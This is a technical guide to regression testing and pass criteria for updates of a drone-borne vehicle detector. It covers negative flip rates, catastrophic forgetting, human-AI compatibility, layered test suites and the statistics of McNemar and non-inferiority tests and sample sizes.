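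### Four changes to the detector

The table applies the analysis to four possible changes. The approval levels are suggestions, and a real project would have to match them to its own rules.

| Change | Claims affected | Evidence kept | Tests repeated | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New winter images | Everything about what the detector gets right, with or without snow | Summer data records and test images; evidence about unrelated software | All automated tests, summer and winter; trial with analysts; check on the drone | Risk owner |
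| Lower decision threshold, 0.50 to 0.45 | False boxes; analysts' workload | Stored scores; proof that no box disappears | Recalculate results from stored scores; short trial with analysts | Named safety engineer if an approved plan covers it; otherwise control board and risk owner |
| New library version | Same outputs as before; speed; security | Accuracy results, if every label and displayed box matches | Run all stored test images on both versions; timing; installation check | Specialists under the control board if outputs match; otherwise treat as a new model |
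| New vehicle class, fire engines | All labels; requirements; messages to the ground station; analysts' instructions | Existing images, after relabelling; tests of the height limit | All automated tests; ground station tests; trial with analysts | Risk owner and owner of the ground station's safety case |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45 is an exception to the rule that any change can affect any behaviour. Every box that scored at least 0.50 also scores at least 0.45, so every ambulance that appeared on the analyst's screen will still appear. The team can prove this without running the model. But the extra boxes might distract the analyst from the ambulance, and only a trial with people would show whether they do.

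A new library can round numbers slightly differently, so a vehicle that scored 0.50001 might now score 0.49999 and disappear from the screen. The team should therefore compare the boxes and labels that analysts see, as well as the raw scores.

Adding a fire engine class takes more work than adding one label. The correct label for a fire engine used to be "lorry", so some old test labels become wrong. Fire engines and ambulances also share flashing lights and bright markings, so the updated model could mistake ambulances it used to identify correctly for fire engines.

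### When small changes add up

A detector can pass the review of every update and still differ greatly from the last version assessed in full. Suppose version 1.5 labels 940 of 1,000 summer ambulance images correctly, and the project allows each update to label up to 10 fewer images correctly than the version before it.

| Version | Correct labels | Lost since previous version | Lost since version 1.5 |
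|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.5 | 940 | – | – |
| First update | 932 | 8 | 8 |
| Second update | 925 | 7 | 15 |
| Third update | 917 | 8 | 23 |
| Fourth update | 909 | 8 | 31 |
| Fifth update | 902 | 7 | 38 |

Every update passes, but the number of mistakes rises from 60 to 98. A limit of d lost correct labels per update allows k updates to lose k × d in total. A second limit, of 20 correct labels lost since version 1.5, would have stopped the third update.

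FDA wants manufacturers to test a modified device against both the original and the last modified version. Testing against only the original could miss a decline. If one update raised the detector's score to 960 and the next lowered it to 941, the newer version would still beat version 1.5, but analysts would have lost 19 correct labels they had come to rely on. American law has a related safeguard for when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one. The manufacturer must use the existing device as FDA cleared or approved it, before any changes under a plan.

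Total scores can also hide how much has changed. If each update alters the answers on 2% of images, five updates could alter up to 10% of them without changing the total. The team should therefore compare each image's result with the one stored for version 1.5.

Changes outside the model can combine as well. At 7 boxes a minute, an analyst spends 21 seconds checking them. Lowering the threshold might raise this to 12 boxes and 36 seconds, while giving the analyst two drones at the old threshold would raise it to 14 boxes and 42 seconds. Either change alone stays within the 45-second limit, but together they produce 24 boxes a minute, which take 72 seconds to check. Two approvers could each reasonably accept one of the changes and leave the analyst with more work than fits into a minute. Each impact analysis should therefore start from everything that has changed since the last full assessment,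 including how people use the system.

The project should also decide in advance what will trigger a full reassessment of the safety case. For the detector, the triggers could include a new type of vehicle, a new operating condition, a use in which mistakes would do more harm, and a breach of the 20-label limit. Reassessing on a fixed date or after a fixed number of updates would catch some of the problems these triggers miss. Version 1.5 should remain the reference until a later version passes a full reassessment. If the team moved the reference after every routine approval, each new limit would be set from a lower score.

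## Choosing regression tests and pass criteria

A limit on the drop in correct labels stops an update that lowers the score, but an update can raise the score and still do harm by introducing new mistakes. The test team has to compare the two versions' labels image by image to find those mistakes.

Suppose the team runs versions 1.4 and 1.5 of the detector on 2,000 independent test images without snow, each showing one vehicle. Version 1.4 finds the vehicle and labels it correctly in 1,840 images (92%), and version 1.5 does so in 1,860 (93%).

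| | Version 1.5 right | Version 1.5 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4 right | 1,800 | 40 | 1,840 |
| Version 1.4 wrong | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Total | 1,860 | 140 | 2,000 |

Version 1.5 fixes 60 errors and makes 40 new ones. Each new error is a negative flip, a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate, as Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined it, is the number of negative flips divided by the number of all cases:

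negative flip rate = 40 / 2,000 = 2%

The 60 fixes are positive flips, at a rate of 3%. As Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, the change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, here one percentage point. The same gain could come from 20 fixes and no new errors, or from 160 fixes and 140 new errors.

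Sorting the images by vehicle type shows where the new errors are.

| Vehicle | Images | Version 1.4 right | Version 1.5 right | Fixed | Newly wrong | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1,100 | 1,034 | 1,048 | 28 | 14 | 1.3% |
| Lorries | 400 | 352 | 364 | 20 | 8 | 2% |
| Buses | 200 | 181 | 181 | 6 | 6 | 3% |
| Military vehicles | 200 | 176 | 176 | 5 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Ambulances | 100 | 97 | 91 | 1 | 7 | 7% |

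The number of ambulances labelled correctly falls from 97 to 91, because retraining corrects one error and introduces seven. Ambulances make up only 5% of the images, so this lowers the overall score by just 0.3 points. The gain on lorries may have the same cause as the loss on ambulances. If retraining made the detector more likely to output "lorry", it would label more lorries correctly and more ambulances wrongly.

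Other measures use the same counts. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide the number of negative flips by only the cases the old model got right, which gives 40 / 1,840, or 2.2%. The gap between this rate and the rate over all cases is wider when the old model is poor, so anyone comparing two suppliers' rates should check which denominator each used. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) uses the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. That share is 40 of 140 (29%) for all vehicles but 7 of 9 (78%) for ambulances.

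Some negative flips occur because the old model guessed correctly by chance and the updated model got the answer wrong. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) gives a correction for this in multiple-choice questions. If the detector picked one of its five labels at random whenever it couldn't identify the right one, the expected rate of such flips would be (0.08 / 4) × 0.07 = 0.0014. That is about three images in 2,000, so lucky guesses would explain few of the 40 new errors.

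### What training does to old answers

The most severe kind of regression is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning that JSP 936 tells teams to look for. Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, measured it in a detector that finds drones in thermal images. They trained the detector on three public datasets in turn, the last of which has nearly all tiny drones and no large ones. After the final round of training, which used only that dataset, the detector lost 90% of its original score on the first dataset. Its ability to find large drones fell almost to zero within one pass through the new images.

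The update had hardly changed the weights: the old and new sets scored 0.987 on a similarity measure where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the detector began missing large drones because training on the new images did not reward it for finding them. A supplier's assurance that an update changed the weights only slightly is therefore poor evidence that behaviour stayed the same.

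Mixing 300 older images, chosen to cover four sizes of drone, into the last round of training cut the loss from 90% to about 46%. Picking the images at random within each size group cut it to about 33%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the ranking of the two selection methods may not hold, but both results suggest that the old images need to cover every size.

Version 1.5 shouldn't forget on this scale, because its developers trained on summer and winter images together. The danger would have been much greater if they had saved time by training version 1.4 further on winter images alone. But keeping the old data doesn't prevent negative flips. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that the straightforward method, retraining on old and new data together, leads to a high negative flip rate.

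Negative flips appear even when the data stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of images, but their results differed on 10.4%. If half of those differences are losses, replacing one classifier with the other would make about one in 15 correct answers wrong without improving overall accuracy.

Developers can reduce this by penalising departures from the old model's correct answers. Yan and colleagues call their version focal distillation:

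total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × Σ (α + β × cᵢ) × dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the distance between the two models' outputs for training image i, and cᵢ is 1 if the old model got it right and 0 otherwise. The developers choose λ, α and β. A large β keeps the new model close to the old one mainly where the old one was right, so the new model copies fewer mistakes. With a smaller classifier, this method cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and left accuracy almost unchanged. Averaging the outputs of several models cut the rate to 1.70%, but needed 187 million weights instead of 12 million, which could be too many for a drone.

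Recent work finds smaller gains in harder settings. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studies updates that add new classes, as adding fire engines to the detector would. More classes narrow the gap between the scores for the right class and its nearest rival, so a slight shift can change the answer. On a large public image set, the paper's method cut the negative flip rate from 9.15% to about 6%, compared with 7.24% for the best earlier method. Ghiani and colleagues found that updated malware detectors missed up to 3–6% of the malicious programs they had previously caught. Adding focal distillation cut this by up to half. *STAR-IOD* (2026) tests a method designed to limit forgetting in detectors for remote-sensing images, but still reports losses on most of the older classes.

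A project might demand no negative flips. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried this at Fujitsu with a classifier trained on car images for security use. They searched for small changes to the weights that would fix one kind of error, trying 66 settings with ten runs each. For partly hidden cars, they prevented a fall in overall accuracy but not individual new errors. For front and rear views, they prevented both, but accuracy improved little. When they required no new errors in either the training or the test images, they could fix at most one error.

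If the team could predict the negative flips, it could test only those cases. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of negative flips in six language model updates that raised average scores by 4 to 29 points. Low confidence by the old model predicted flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions but only weakly on programming, and no other sign worked across all the tasks and updates. Image detectors may behave differently, but until someone shows that they do, the images that were easy for version 1.4 need testing too.

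### How a better model can make a worse team

An update can also disrupt what users have learned about a model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with paid online workers, who judged whether objects in a game were defective. An AI advised them and was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting good advice, lost 16 cents for accepting bad advice, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. To make money, they had to learn when the AI failed, for example on blue squares.

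Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the updated AI failed only on some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares. If it failed on different objects, they did worse than they would have without the update, because they trusted it on objects it now got wrong until they learned which ones those were.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In one of their tests, a model that predicts hospital deaths became more accurate overall when trained on more data, but its compatibility score was only 40%. Version 1.5 scores 98% (1,800 of 1,840) for all vehicles and 93% (90 of 97) for ambulances.

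Users adapt to updates, and *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that the drop in joint performance is temporary but could be dangerous while it lasts. This is a reason to have a second analyst check a larger share of the drone's images in the first weeks after an update.

Telling analysts that the model has changed may not be enough. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people corrected a software agent in a simple grid game, then judged whether the updated agent was better. They tended to assume it was, but judged more accurately after watching the two versions side by side in a situation where their results differed most. Trained analysts aren't game players, but the method is easy to copy. A briefing on version 1.5 could show the seven ambulances it newly mislabels beside version 1.4's correct labels, though those images would then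 no longer count as independent evidence.

### A test suite in six layers

No single kind of test would find all these problems. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a slide deck from the Pentagon's digital and AI office, separates tests of the model from tests of the whole system, tests of how well the system helps its users, and tests in realistic missions. The suite below divides the model tests further.

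| Layer | Example for the detector | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cases from known hazards and past incidents | Ambulances that version 1.4 once labelled as lorries | Failures that nobody has yet seen or imagined |
| Slices across the operational design domain | Buses on wet roads; ambulances in low sun | Failures in combinations with few or no images |
| Boundary and out-of-domain inputs | Fading light at dusk; falling snow; images taken after dark | Real conditions unlike the staged or altered images |
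| New cases for the intended change | Each type of vehicle on snow and on cleared ground | Damage to things the update wasn't meant to change |
| Whole-system tests | Boxes passing from the drone to the analyst's screen | Rare model errors, since each run includes few vehicles |
| Trials with operators | Analysts working through the same mission with each version | Rare errors, and habits that take weeks to form |

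The model tests also need images with no vehicles in them. Otherwise a detector that marked every snow-covered rock as a car could pass.

*Learning on the Fly* (2026) provides a simple routine for the slices. Its detector for indoor drones learns one new type of object at a time, and each update is followed by tests on the new type and every earlier one. The team should also slice by features that no one normally labels. Nguyen and colleagues found the collapse on large drones by sorting the results by size, and vehicles also vary in apparent size when seen from different heights.

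Testing every combination of conditions is rarely practical. Suppose the team records three levels each of snow cover, light, height and viewing angle, and four backgrounds. That makes 324 combinations for each type of vehicle, but 16 well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of conditions at least once. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) calls this approach combinatorial testing, and cites studies of ordinary software in which six or fewer interacting features triggered most failures. Testing only pairs could miss a failure that takes three conditions together, such as a detector failing to recognise an ambulance only on snow, in low sun and from a steep angle.

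At the boundaries, the team can alter an image in a way that shouldn't affect its label, such as rotating or slightly darkening it, and check that the label stays the same. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) used in *Alteron* to compare versions of text classifiers on a fixed set of examples. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but on the 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share of answers that stayed the same when extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%.

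*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a similar loss, in which the new model still gets a case right but a small, deliberate change to the input can now make it fail. Ordinary accuracy tests can't detect this. Metamorphic tests check whether outputs are consistent, not whether they are correct, so a detector that labels an ambulance as a lorry from every angle would pass.

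The team can also use unlabelled footage by running both versions on the same images and having people check only those where the outputs differ. In the example test, at least 100 of the 2,000 images, or 5%, gave different results. At that rate, 10,000 unlabelled images would produce about 500 to check. The comparison can't reveal an ambulance that both versions miss in the same way, so the team still needs all the labelled tests.

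### Setting the pass criteria

The team should write down its pass criteria before anyone runs version 1.5 on the test images, because it is easy to find reasons to excuse results after seeing them. For example, someone might notice that the seven images version 1.5 newly gets wrong show only two different ambulances. That may well matter, but the team should respond by photographing more ambulances rather than relaxing the limit.

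An invented set of criteria gives these results when applied to the example. The next section covers whether the limits are sensible for so few ambulances.

| Criterion | Limit | Version 1.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for all vehicles | At least 90% right | 93% | Pass |
| Floor for ambulances | At least 95% right | 91% | Fail |
| Net loss for any type of vehicle | At most 1 percentage point | 6 points for ambulances | Fail |
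| Negative flip rate for any type | At most 3% | 7% for ambulances | Fail |
| Named cases | All 30 right | All 30 right | Pass |

An absolute floor prevents a team from approving a poor model because the last one was just as poor. The team also needs a limit on net loss, because a model that drops from 97 correct ambulances to 95 could still meet the floor. The limit on negative flips catches new errors that are offset by gains elsewhere and so leave the score unchanged. Version 1.5 gets as many buses right as version 1.4 did, but it gets six wrong that version 1.4 got right, and analysts who have learned where version 1.4 fails might not expect those errors.

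Named cases are specific images that every version must get right, such as a clearly marked ambulance outside a hospital. The list should be short, because Nakagawa and colleagues' results suggest that protecting every correct answer would leave almost no room for improvement. Each image also needs a label that nobody disputes. If the developers know the cases, the model may memorise them, so the test team should keep some similar images to itself. Version 1.5 passes all 30 named cases but no longer recognises six ambulances in other images, so passing a short list is weak evidence of how a model performs on other images.

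Software can enforce such rules. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes a document classifier whose owners list the classes that matter most. The release program blocks any new version that scores lower than the current one on a listed class or on a frozen test set. If the owners list no classes, the program doesn't check individual classes, so this protection depends on someone having considered which errors are serious.

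Not every failed check has to block a release. Hossain and colleagues let teams choose which regressions block a release and which only produce a warning, and 11 of the 16 regressions they found were blocking. For the detector, a failure on ambulances should block the release, but a rise in swapped errors on buses could go to a safety engineer for review.

Training can't guarantee that a model will meet a ceiling on negative flips, so the finished model still has to be tested against it. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work by Xie and colleagues that began with a fixed ceiling, then relaxed it into a penalty during training.

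### When several fixes might justify a new error

Leaving ambulances aside, version 1.5 gets 26 more images right than version 1.4. It gets six fewer ambulances right. If a wrong answer on an ambulance is w times as bad as one on any other vehicle, the update does more good than harm only if

26 > 6 × w

which means that w must be less than about 4.3. Most people would probably put it far higher.

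Pass criteria could reasonably allow some new errors in return for fixing old ones. Rejecting version 1.5 would leave 60 known errors in place, and some of those may be military vehicles labelled as cars, which could put soldiers in danger. A rule against any new errors on ambulances would also block a version that corrected ten ambulance errors and introduced one.

The objection is that the people who gain are not the people who lose. Patients in an ambulance gain nothing when the detector labels lorries more accurately. This seems a good reason to forbid exchanges between ambulances and other vehicles, whatever the ratio, and to allow them among ambulances when the new errors are no more serious than the old. An error count doesn't show how serious the errors are. If version 1.5 stopped labelling one ambulance as a lorry but began to label another as a military vehicle, the score would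 stay the same but the detector would be more dangerous. The test report should therefore record the wrong label given to each misclassified vehicle.

The risk owner should decide which trade-offs are acceptable, with advice from lawyers and the analysts' commanders, because the risk owner has to accept the risk. The test team can report the counts. The developers shouldn't make the decision, because they want their version released. If a version fails and the risk owner still wants to release it, the safety case should record the failed criterion, the reason for the exception and the name of the person who accepted it.

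There are often better choices than accepting the loss. The developers could retrain with a stronger penalty for losing correct answers on ambulances. The unit could also keep version 1.4 for flights without snow and use version 1.5 only over snow, if it passes its winter tests. Choosing between versions image by image is harder. Sheng and Lu tried using the old language model for the 10% of questions that looked riskiest. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, because using the old model also gave up some of the new model's fixes.

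### How a test set wears out

Each time the team uses a test set to choose between models, the set becomes a little less independent, even if the developers never see an image. Suppose they submit ten candidates for version 1.5, all of which would get 91% of ambulances right in the long run. The floor is 95 out of 100. Each candidate has about a 10% chance of reaching it by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of the ten would pass is

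1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or 65%. The true figure would be lower, since models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same images, but it would still be above 10%. The developers would then release the lucky candidate with a test report that overstates how well it recognises ambulances.

The developers should choose between candidate models on their own test data and submit only the one they intend to release. The test team can limit the number of submissions, perhaps to three for each update. The safety case should record how many were made, because a pass at the first attempt is better evidence than the same score at the tenth.

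Test images also go out of date, even if unused, because ambulances get new markings, roads change and units fly in new places. CDAO advises testers to keep adjusting the split between training and test data, and to save some data for later because the first split will almost certainly be wrong. For the detector, the test team could collect more images than it needs each season and leave a third unopened until the next update.

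Fresh images make scores harder to compare. Suppose version 1.4 scored 92% on the old images, and the team adds 500 fresh ones for the next test and runs both versions on them. Version 1.4 gets 440 right, or 88%, and version 1.5 gets 455 right, or 91%. The fresh images are harder, and version 1.5 is three points better on them, even though its score is lower than the 92% version 1.4 got on the old images.

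Running both versions on both sets of images also helps to show wear. If the later version beats its predecessor by five points on the old images but only one on the fresh ones, repeated selection on the old images may have inflated that result, though chance or a difference in conditions could also explain the gap. The team can then move the worn images to the fixed cases and use them to check whether old faults have returned. It should keep some of the original images unchanged for as long as they remain realistic, to compare each new version with the last one that passed a full assessment.

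The test program also has to stay the same. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that revising the program that runs and scores the tests can change which tests a model passes, even when the model's weights are fixed. For the detector, this could happen if someone changed how closely a box must fit a vehicle to count as a find. After any such change, or any correction to the labels, the team has to score both versions again, so it needs a working copy of version 1.4 even after no drone uses it.

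## Calculating how many test cases are enough

The example criteria allow version 1.5 a net loss of at most one percentage point on any type of vehicle. With 100 ambulance images, one point is a single image, and chance can easily move the score by more than that. Suppose the two versions are equally good in the long run but their results differ on eight of the 100 images, each as likely to be a new error as a fix. Version 1.5 would exceed the limit 36% of the time. If it were really two points worse than version 1.4, it would stay within the limit 35% of the time. The limit may be sensible, but the test team needs far more than 100 images to apply it reliably.

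### Testing both versions on the same images

Any test uses only a sample of the images the drone could meet, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how far a result typically strays from the true value for this reason. If the team tried version 1.4 on one set of 2,000 images and version 1.5 on another, one set might happen to contain more fog. The standard error of the difference between their scores would be

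√(0.92 × 0.08 / 2,000 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0083

or 0.83 percentage points. If both versions label the same 2,000 images, an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of this variation cancels out. What remains comes from the 5% of images on which their results differ:

√((0.05 − 0.01²) / 2,000) ≈ 0.0050

With separate sets, the team would need about 5,600 images for each version to be as precise.

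Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison for language models because it adds precision without extra testing. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, estimate that ignoring the pairing would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 for a typical compressed language model, so a team could dismiss a real decline as noise.

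### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the images whose results changed. If the two versions are equally accurate, each of the 100 changed images is as likely to be a fix as a new error, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, 60 fixes to 40 new errors, in either direction:

p = 2 × P(60 or more heads in 100 tosses) ≈ 0.057

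By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05, so version 1.5's overall gain just misses.

This is the exact form of the test, and Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against it because it is too cautious. At the 5% level, it should raise a false alarm up to 5% of the time when nothing has changed, but in their calculations, which covered up to 100 pairs, it averaged only 2%. They prefer the mid-p form, which counts half the probability of the observed split. Its false alarm rate did not exceed 5% in any of their 9,595 scenarios. For version 1.5 it gives a p-value of about 0.046, which is significant. The team should therefore state in the test plan which form it will use, so that nobody can pick the more convenient answer afterwards.

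A medical example from Fagerland and colleagues matches the ambulance example. Of 21 children tested for a lung problem before and after a stem cell transplant, seven had results that changed in one direction and one had a result that changed in the other. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. With so few changes, the usual shortcut formula is unreliable. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches to coin-toss probabilities when fewer than 20 cases have changed.

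### Why "no significant loss" doesn't mean "no loss"

Suppose a team tests so few ambulances that only five results change, and all five are new errors. The exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the team could truthfully report "no significant loss" even though every change was for the worse. A rule that approves any update without a significant loss therefore makes it easier to get a worse model approved by testing it on fewer cases.

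Kübler and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a test will detect a real loss, known as its power. For a test that looks only for losses and raises false alarms 5% of the time,

power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − L × √(n / d))

Here L is the true loss, n is the number of images, d is the share of images on which the versions' results differ, and Φ gives the area under the normal curve to the left of a value. If version 1.5 were really two points worse on ambulances and the two versions' results differed on 8% of them, a test with 100 images would have a power of only 17%, meaning it would miss the loss about five times in six.

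A very large test can detect a loss too small to matter. Kübler and colleagues ran a language model on 25,282 questions, then ran it again with part of its working memory stored in a less precise number format. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, with a p-value of about 0.00002. The loss was almost certainly real, but the p-value doesn't show whether a loss of that size matters.

### The non-inferiority test

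A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the new version is worse by at least a stated margin, and the team needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which each stroke patient has one ward round in person and another by video on the same day. The doctors want to show that video assessments are not worse than in-person ones by more than a set margin. The patients correspond to the drone's images, and the two ward rounds to the two versions of the detector.

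If θ is the change in accuracy and m is the margin, the test chooses between two hypotheses:

H₀: θ ≤ −m (the loss is unacceptable)
H₁: θ > −m (any loss is smaller than the margin)

The team calculates a lower bound on the change and compares it with −m:

lower bound = θ − 1.645 × √((d − θ²) / n)

Here θ is the change observed in the test. The factor 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound, so if the team repeated the test many times, the true change would lie above the bound about 95% of the time.

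| | All vehicles | Ambulances |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 2,000 | 100 |
| Share of images with changed results | 5% | 8% |
| Observed change, in percentage points | +1 | −6 |
| Standard error | 0.50 | 2.76 |
| Lower bound | about +0.2 | about −10.5 |
| Margin | −1 | −2 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The overall bound is just above zero even though McNemar's exact test showed no significant gain, because the test is two-sided and the bound accounts only for a possible loss. Conversely, the language model with the less precise memory had a highly significant loss, but its lower bound is about −1.1, so it would pass a margin of −2.

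The formula is an approximation, and a rough one with only eight changed images. Hengelbrock and colleagues describe a more careful method by Tango, which gives about −11.6 for the ambulances. The ambulances clearly fail under either method, but a closer result could depend on which one is used. The simple formula is least reliable when no results change. If all 100 ambulance results had stayed the same, the standard error would be zero, which would seem to prove that there was no loss. But a version that newly mislabels 3% of ambulances would have about a 5% chance of making no new errors on 100 images.

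The team has to set the margin before the test, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with its own limits. A two-point margin means accepting that version 1.5 might mislabel up to two more ambulances in every 100. Ambulances have a wider margin than vehicles overall, even though they matter most, because a one-point margin would require four times as many ambulance images. The risk owner should know this when agreeing to the wider margin.

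### How many images a margin requires

If the two versions are equally accurate, the standard error is √(d/n). To pass, the observed change has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above −m. For this to happen 80% of the time, the margin must be another 0.842 standard errors wide. Setting m equal to (1.645 + 0.842) × √(d/n) and rearranging gives

n = (z_α + z_β)² × d / m²

where z_α = 1.645 sets the one-sided error at 5% and z_β = 0.842 sets the power at 80%. For ambulances,

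n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.08 / 0.02² ≈ 1,240

The test had 100 cases. With that many, a version exactly as good as version 1.4 would have passed only 17% of the time.

| Margin | Images needed if 5% of results differ | Images needed if 8% differ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 120 | 200 |
| 2 points | 770 | 1,240 |
| 1 point | 3,090 | 4,950 |

These figures assume no true difference between the versions. If version 1.5 were really one point worse on ambulances, it would be only one point from the two-point margin, and the team would need about 4,950 images for it to have the same chance of passing. The 2,000 images of all vehicles were also fewer than the 3,090 in the table for a one-point margin. With 2,000 images, a version exactly as good as version 1.4 would have had about a 64% chance of passing.

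The team has to estimate d before the test, from earlier updates or from a trial on development images. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, point out that counting how often two models' outputs differ doesn't require labels. For the detector, this count will be somewhat too high, because sometimes the two outputs differ but are both wrong. The team would then collect more images than it needs, which is safer than collecting too few.

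Undersized tests are also common outside defence. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites a 2020 finding that many standard language tests are too small to detect the improvements researchers claim. Under plausible assumptions, Miller's formula requires 969 questions to detect a three-point difference.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by removing test cases whose answers are unlikely to change. They dropped almost half of a 12,032-question test and kept most of the changed answers, but in one comparison they lost 356 of 2,472. This method is a poor fit for the detector, because running stored images takes little effort and the hard part is finding ambulances to film.

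### Claims that something never happens

Some errors are serious enough that the safety case should claim they almost never occur. For the detector, one is labelling an ambulance as a military vehicle. The useful evidence here is a long run of tests without a single failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%,

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

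so a run of 299 clean cases would be surprising if the rate were 1% or higher. It therefore supports a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. A claim of below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean cases, and in general the number is about 3/p. If version 1.5 labelled none of its 100 ambulances as military vehicles, the test would support only a rate below about 3%.

The rule applies only if there are no failures. With one failure, the team needs 473 cases to support a failure rate below 1%. It has to plan for a failure before testing starts, because a team that keeps testing until it gets 299 clean results in a row will eventually succeed even with a much worse model. If the developers retrain the detector to correct the failure, the count starts again with new images.

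### Testing many slices

The test team will also look for losses in slices, such as buses on wet roads. Suppose it tests 20 slices, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and version 1.5 is no worse on any of them. If the slices are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each slice is tested at the 0.25% level. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to 5% at most, but it also makes real losses harder to find. With 100 ambulance images, the chance of detecting a true two-point loss falls from 17% to about 2%. This seems the wrong trade for a safety case, because a missed loss could kill people, while a false alarm only leads to some extra testing. It is probably better to keep the 5% level, collect fresh images of any slice that raises an alarm, and test it again,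 since a false alarm has only a 5% chance of recurring.

Kübler and colleagues offer a more refined method for finding a loss confined to one slice. They simulate chance results in every slice and count how often the worst simulated slice is as bad as the worst one observed. For the five types of vehicle, this gives a p-value of about 0.10 for ambulances, compared with 0.035 for a test of ambulances alone. The team can use the smaller figure only because it singled out ambulances before seeing the results. Combining all the slices would not reveal the loss, because fixes on cars and lorries outnumber the new errors on ambulances.

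If version 1.5 has to pass a non-inferiority test in every slice, testing more slices makes it much harder for a good version to get through, without making it easier for a bad one. With 80% power in each of 20 independent slices, an equally good version would pass all of them only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). A project should therefore require this test only for a few slices where a loss would be dangerous.

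### Images from the same flight

All these calculations treat each image as a separate piece of evidence. Images from one flight share the same light, ground and often the same vehicles, so a detector that gets one wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if images from one flight are no more alike than images from different flights and 1 if their results are always the same. For n images in groups of k, the number of independent images that would carry the same information is

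n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 417

for 2,000 images with 20 from each flight and a correlation of 0.2.

Taking more images on each flight helps much less than adding flights. If the team took 40 images on each of the same 100 flights, the equivalent number would rise only from 417 to 455. If it flew 200 flights with 20 images each, the number would double to 833.

The correction can change a decision. If the changes between versions had a correlation of 0.2, the overall standard error would grow from 0.50 points to about 1.1, and the lower bound would fall from +0.2 to −0.8. Version 1.5 would still pass the one-point margin, but only by 0.2 points. The team should measure the correlation on the differences between versions, because it may be lower than the correlation for scores when a dark flight is hard for both versions.

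Miller found large effects of this kind in language tests. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and accounting for the grouping by passage made the standard error three times as large. The test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language model tests are 40 to 60% too small. Its own remedy is to resample whole groups when estimating uncertainty, which for the drone means whole flights. But this needs a reasonable number of flights, and the independent winter set has only ten.

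### An allowance for reusing the test set

Choosing between several models on one test set, as happened with the ten candidates for version 1.5, favours the luckiest. Renggli and colleagues calculated how many labelled cases a test set needs to remain reliable despite this. Their system tests each new model automatically and shows the developers only whether it passed. The figures below are for an error of at most one percentage point, with 99.99% reliability.

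| Quantity to measure within one point | One model | 32 models, results withheld | 32 models, pass or fail reported each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new model | 46,000 | 63,000 | 157,000 |
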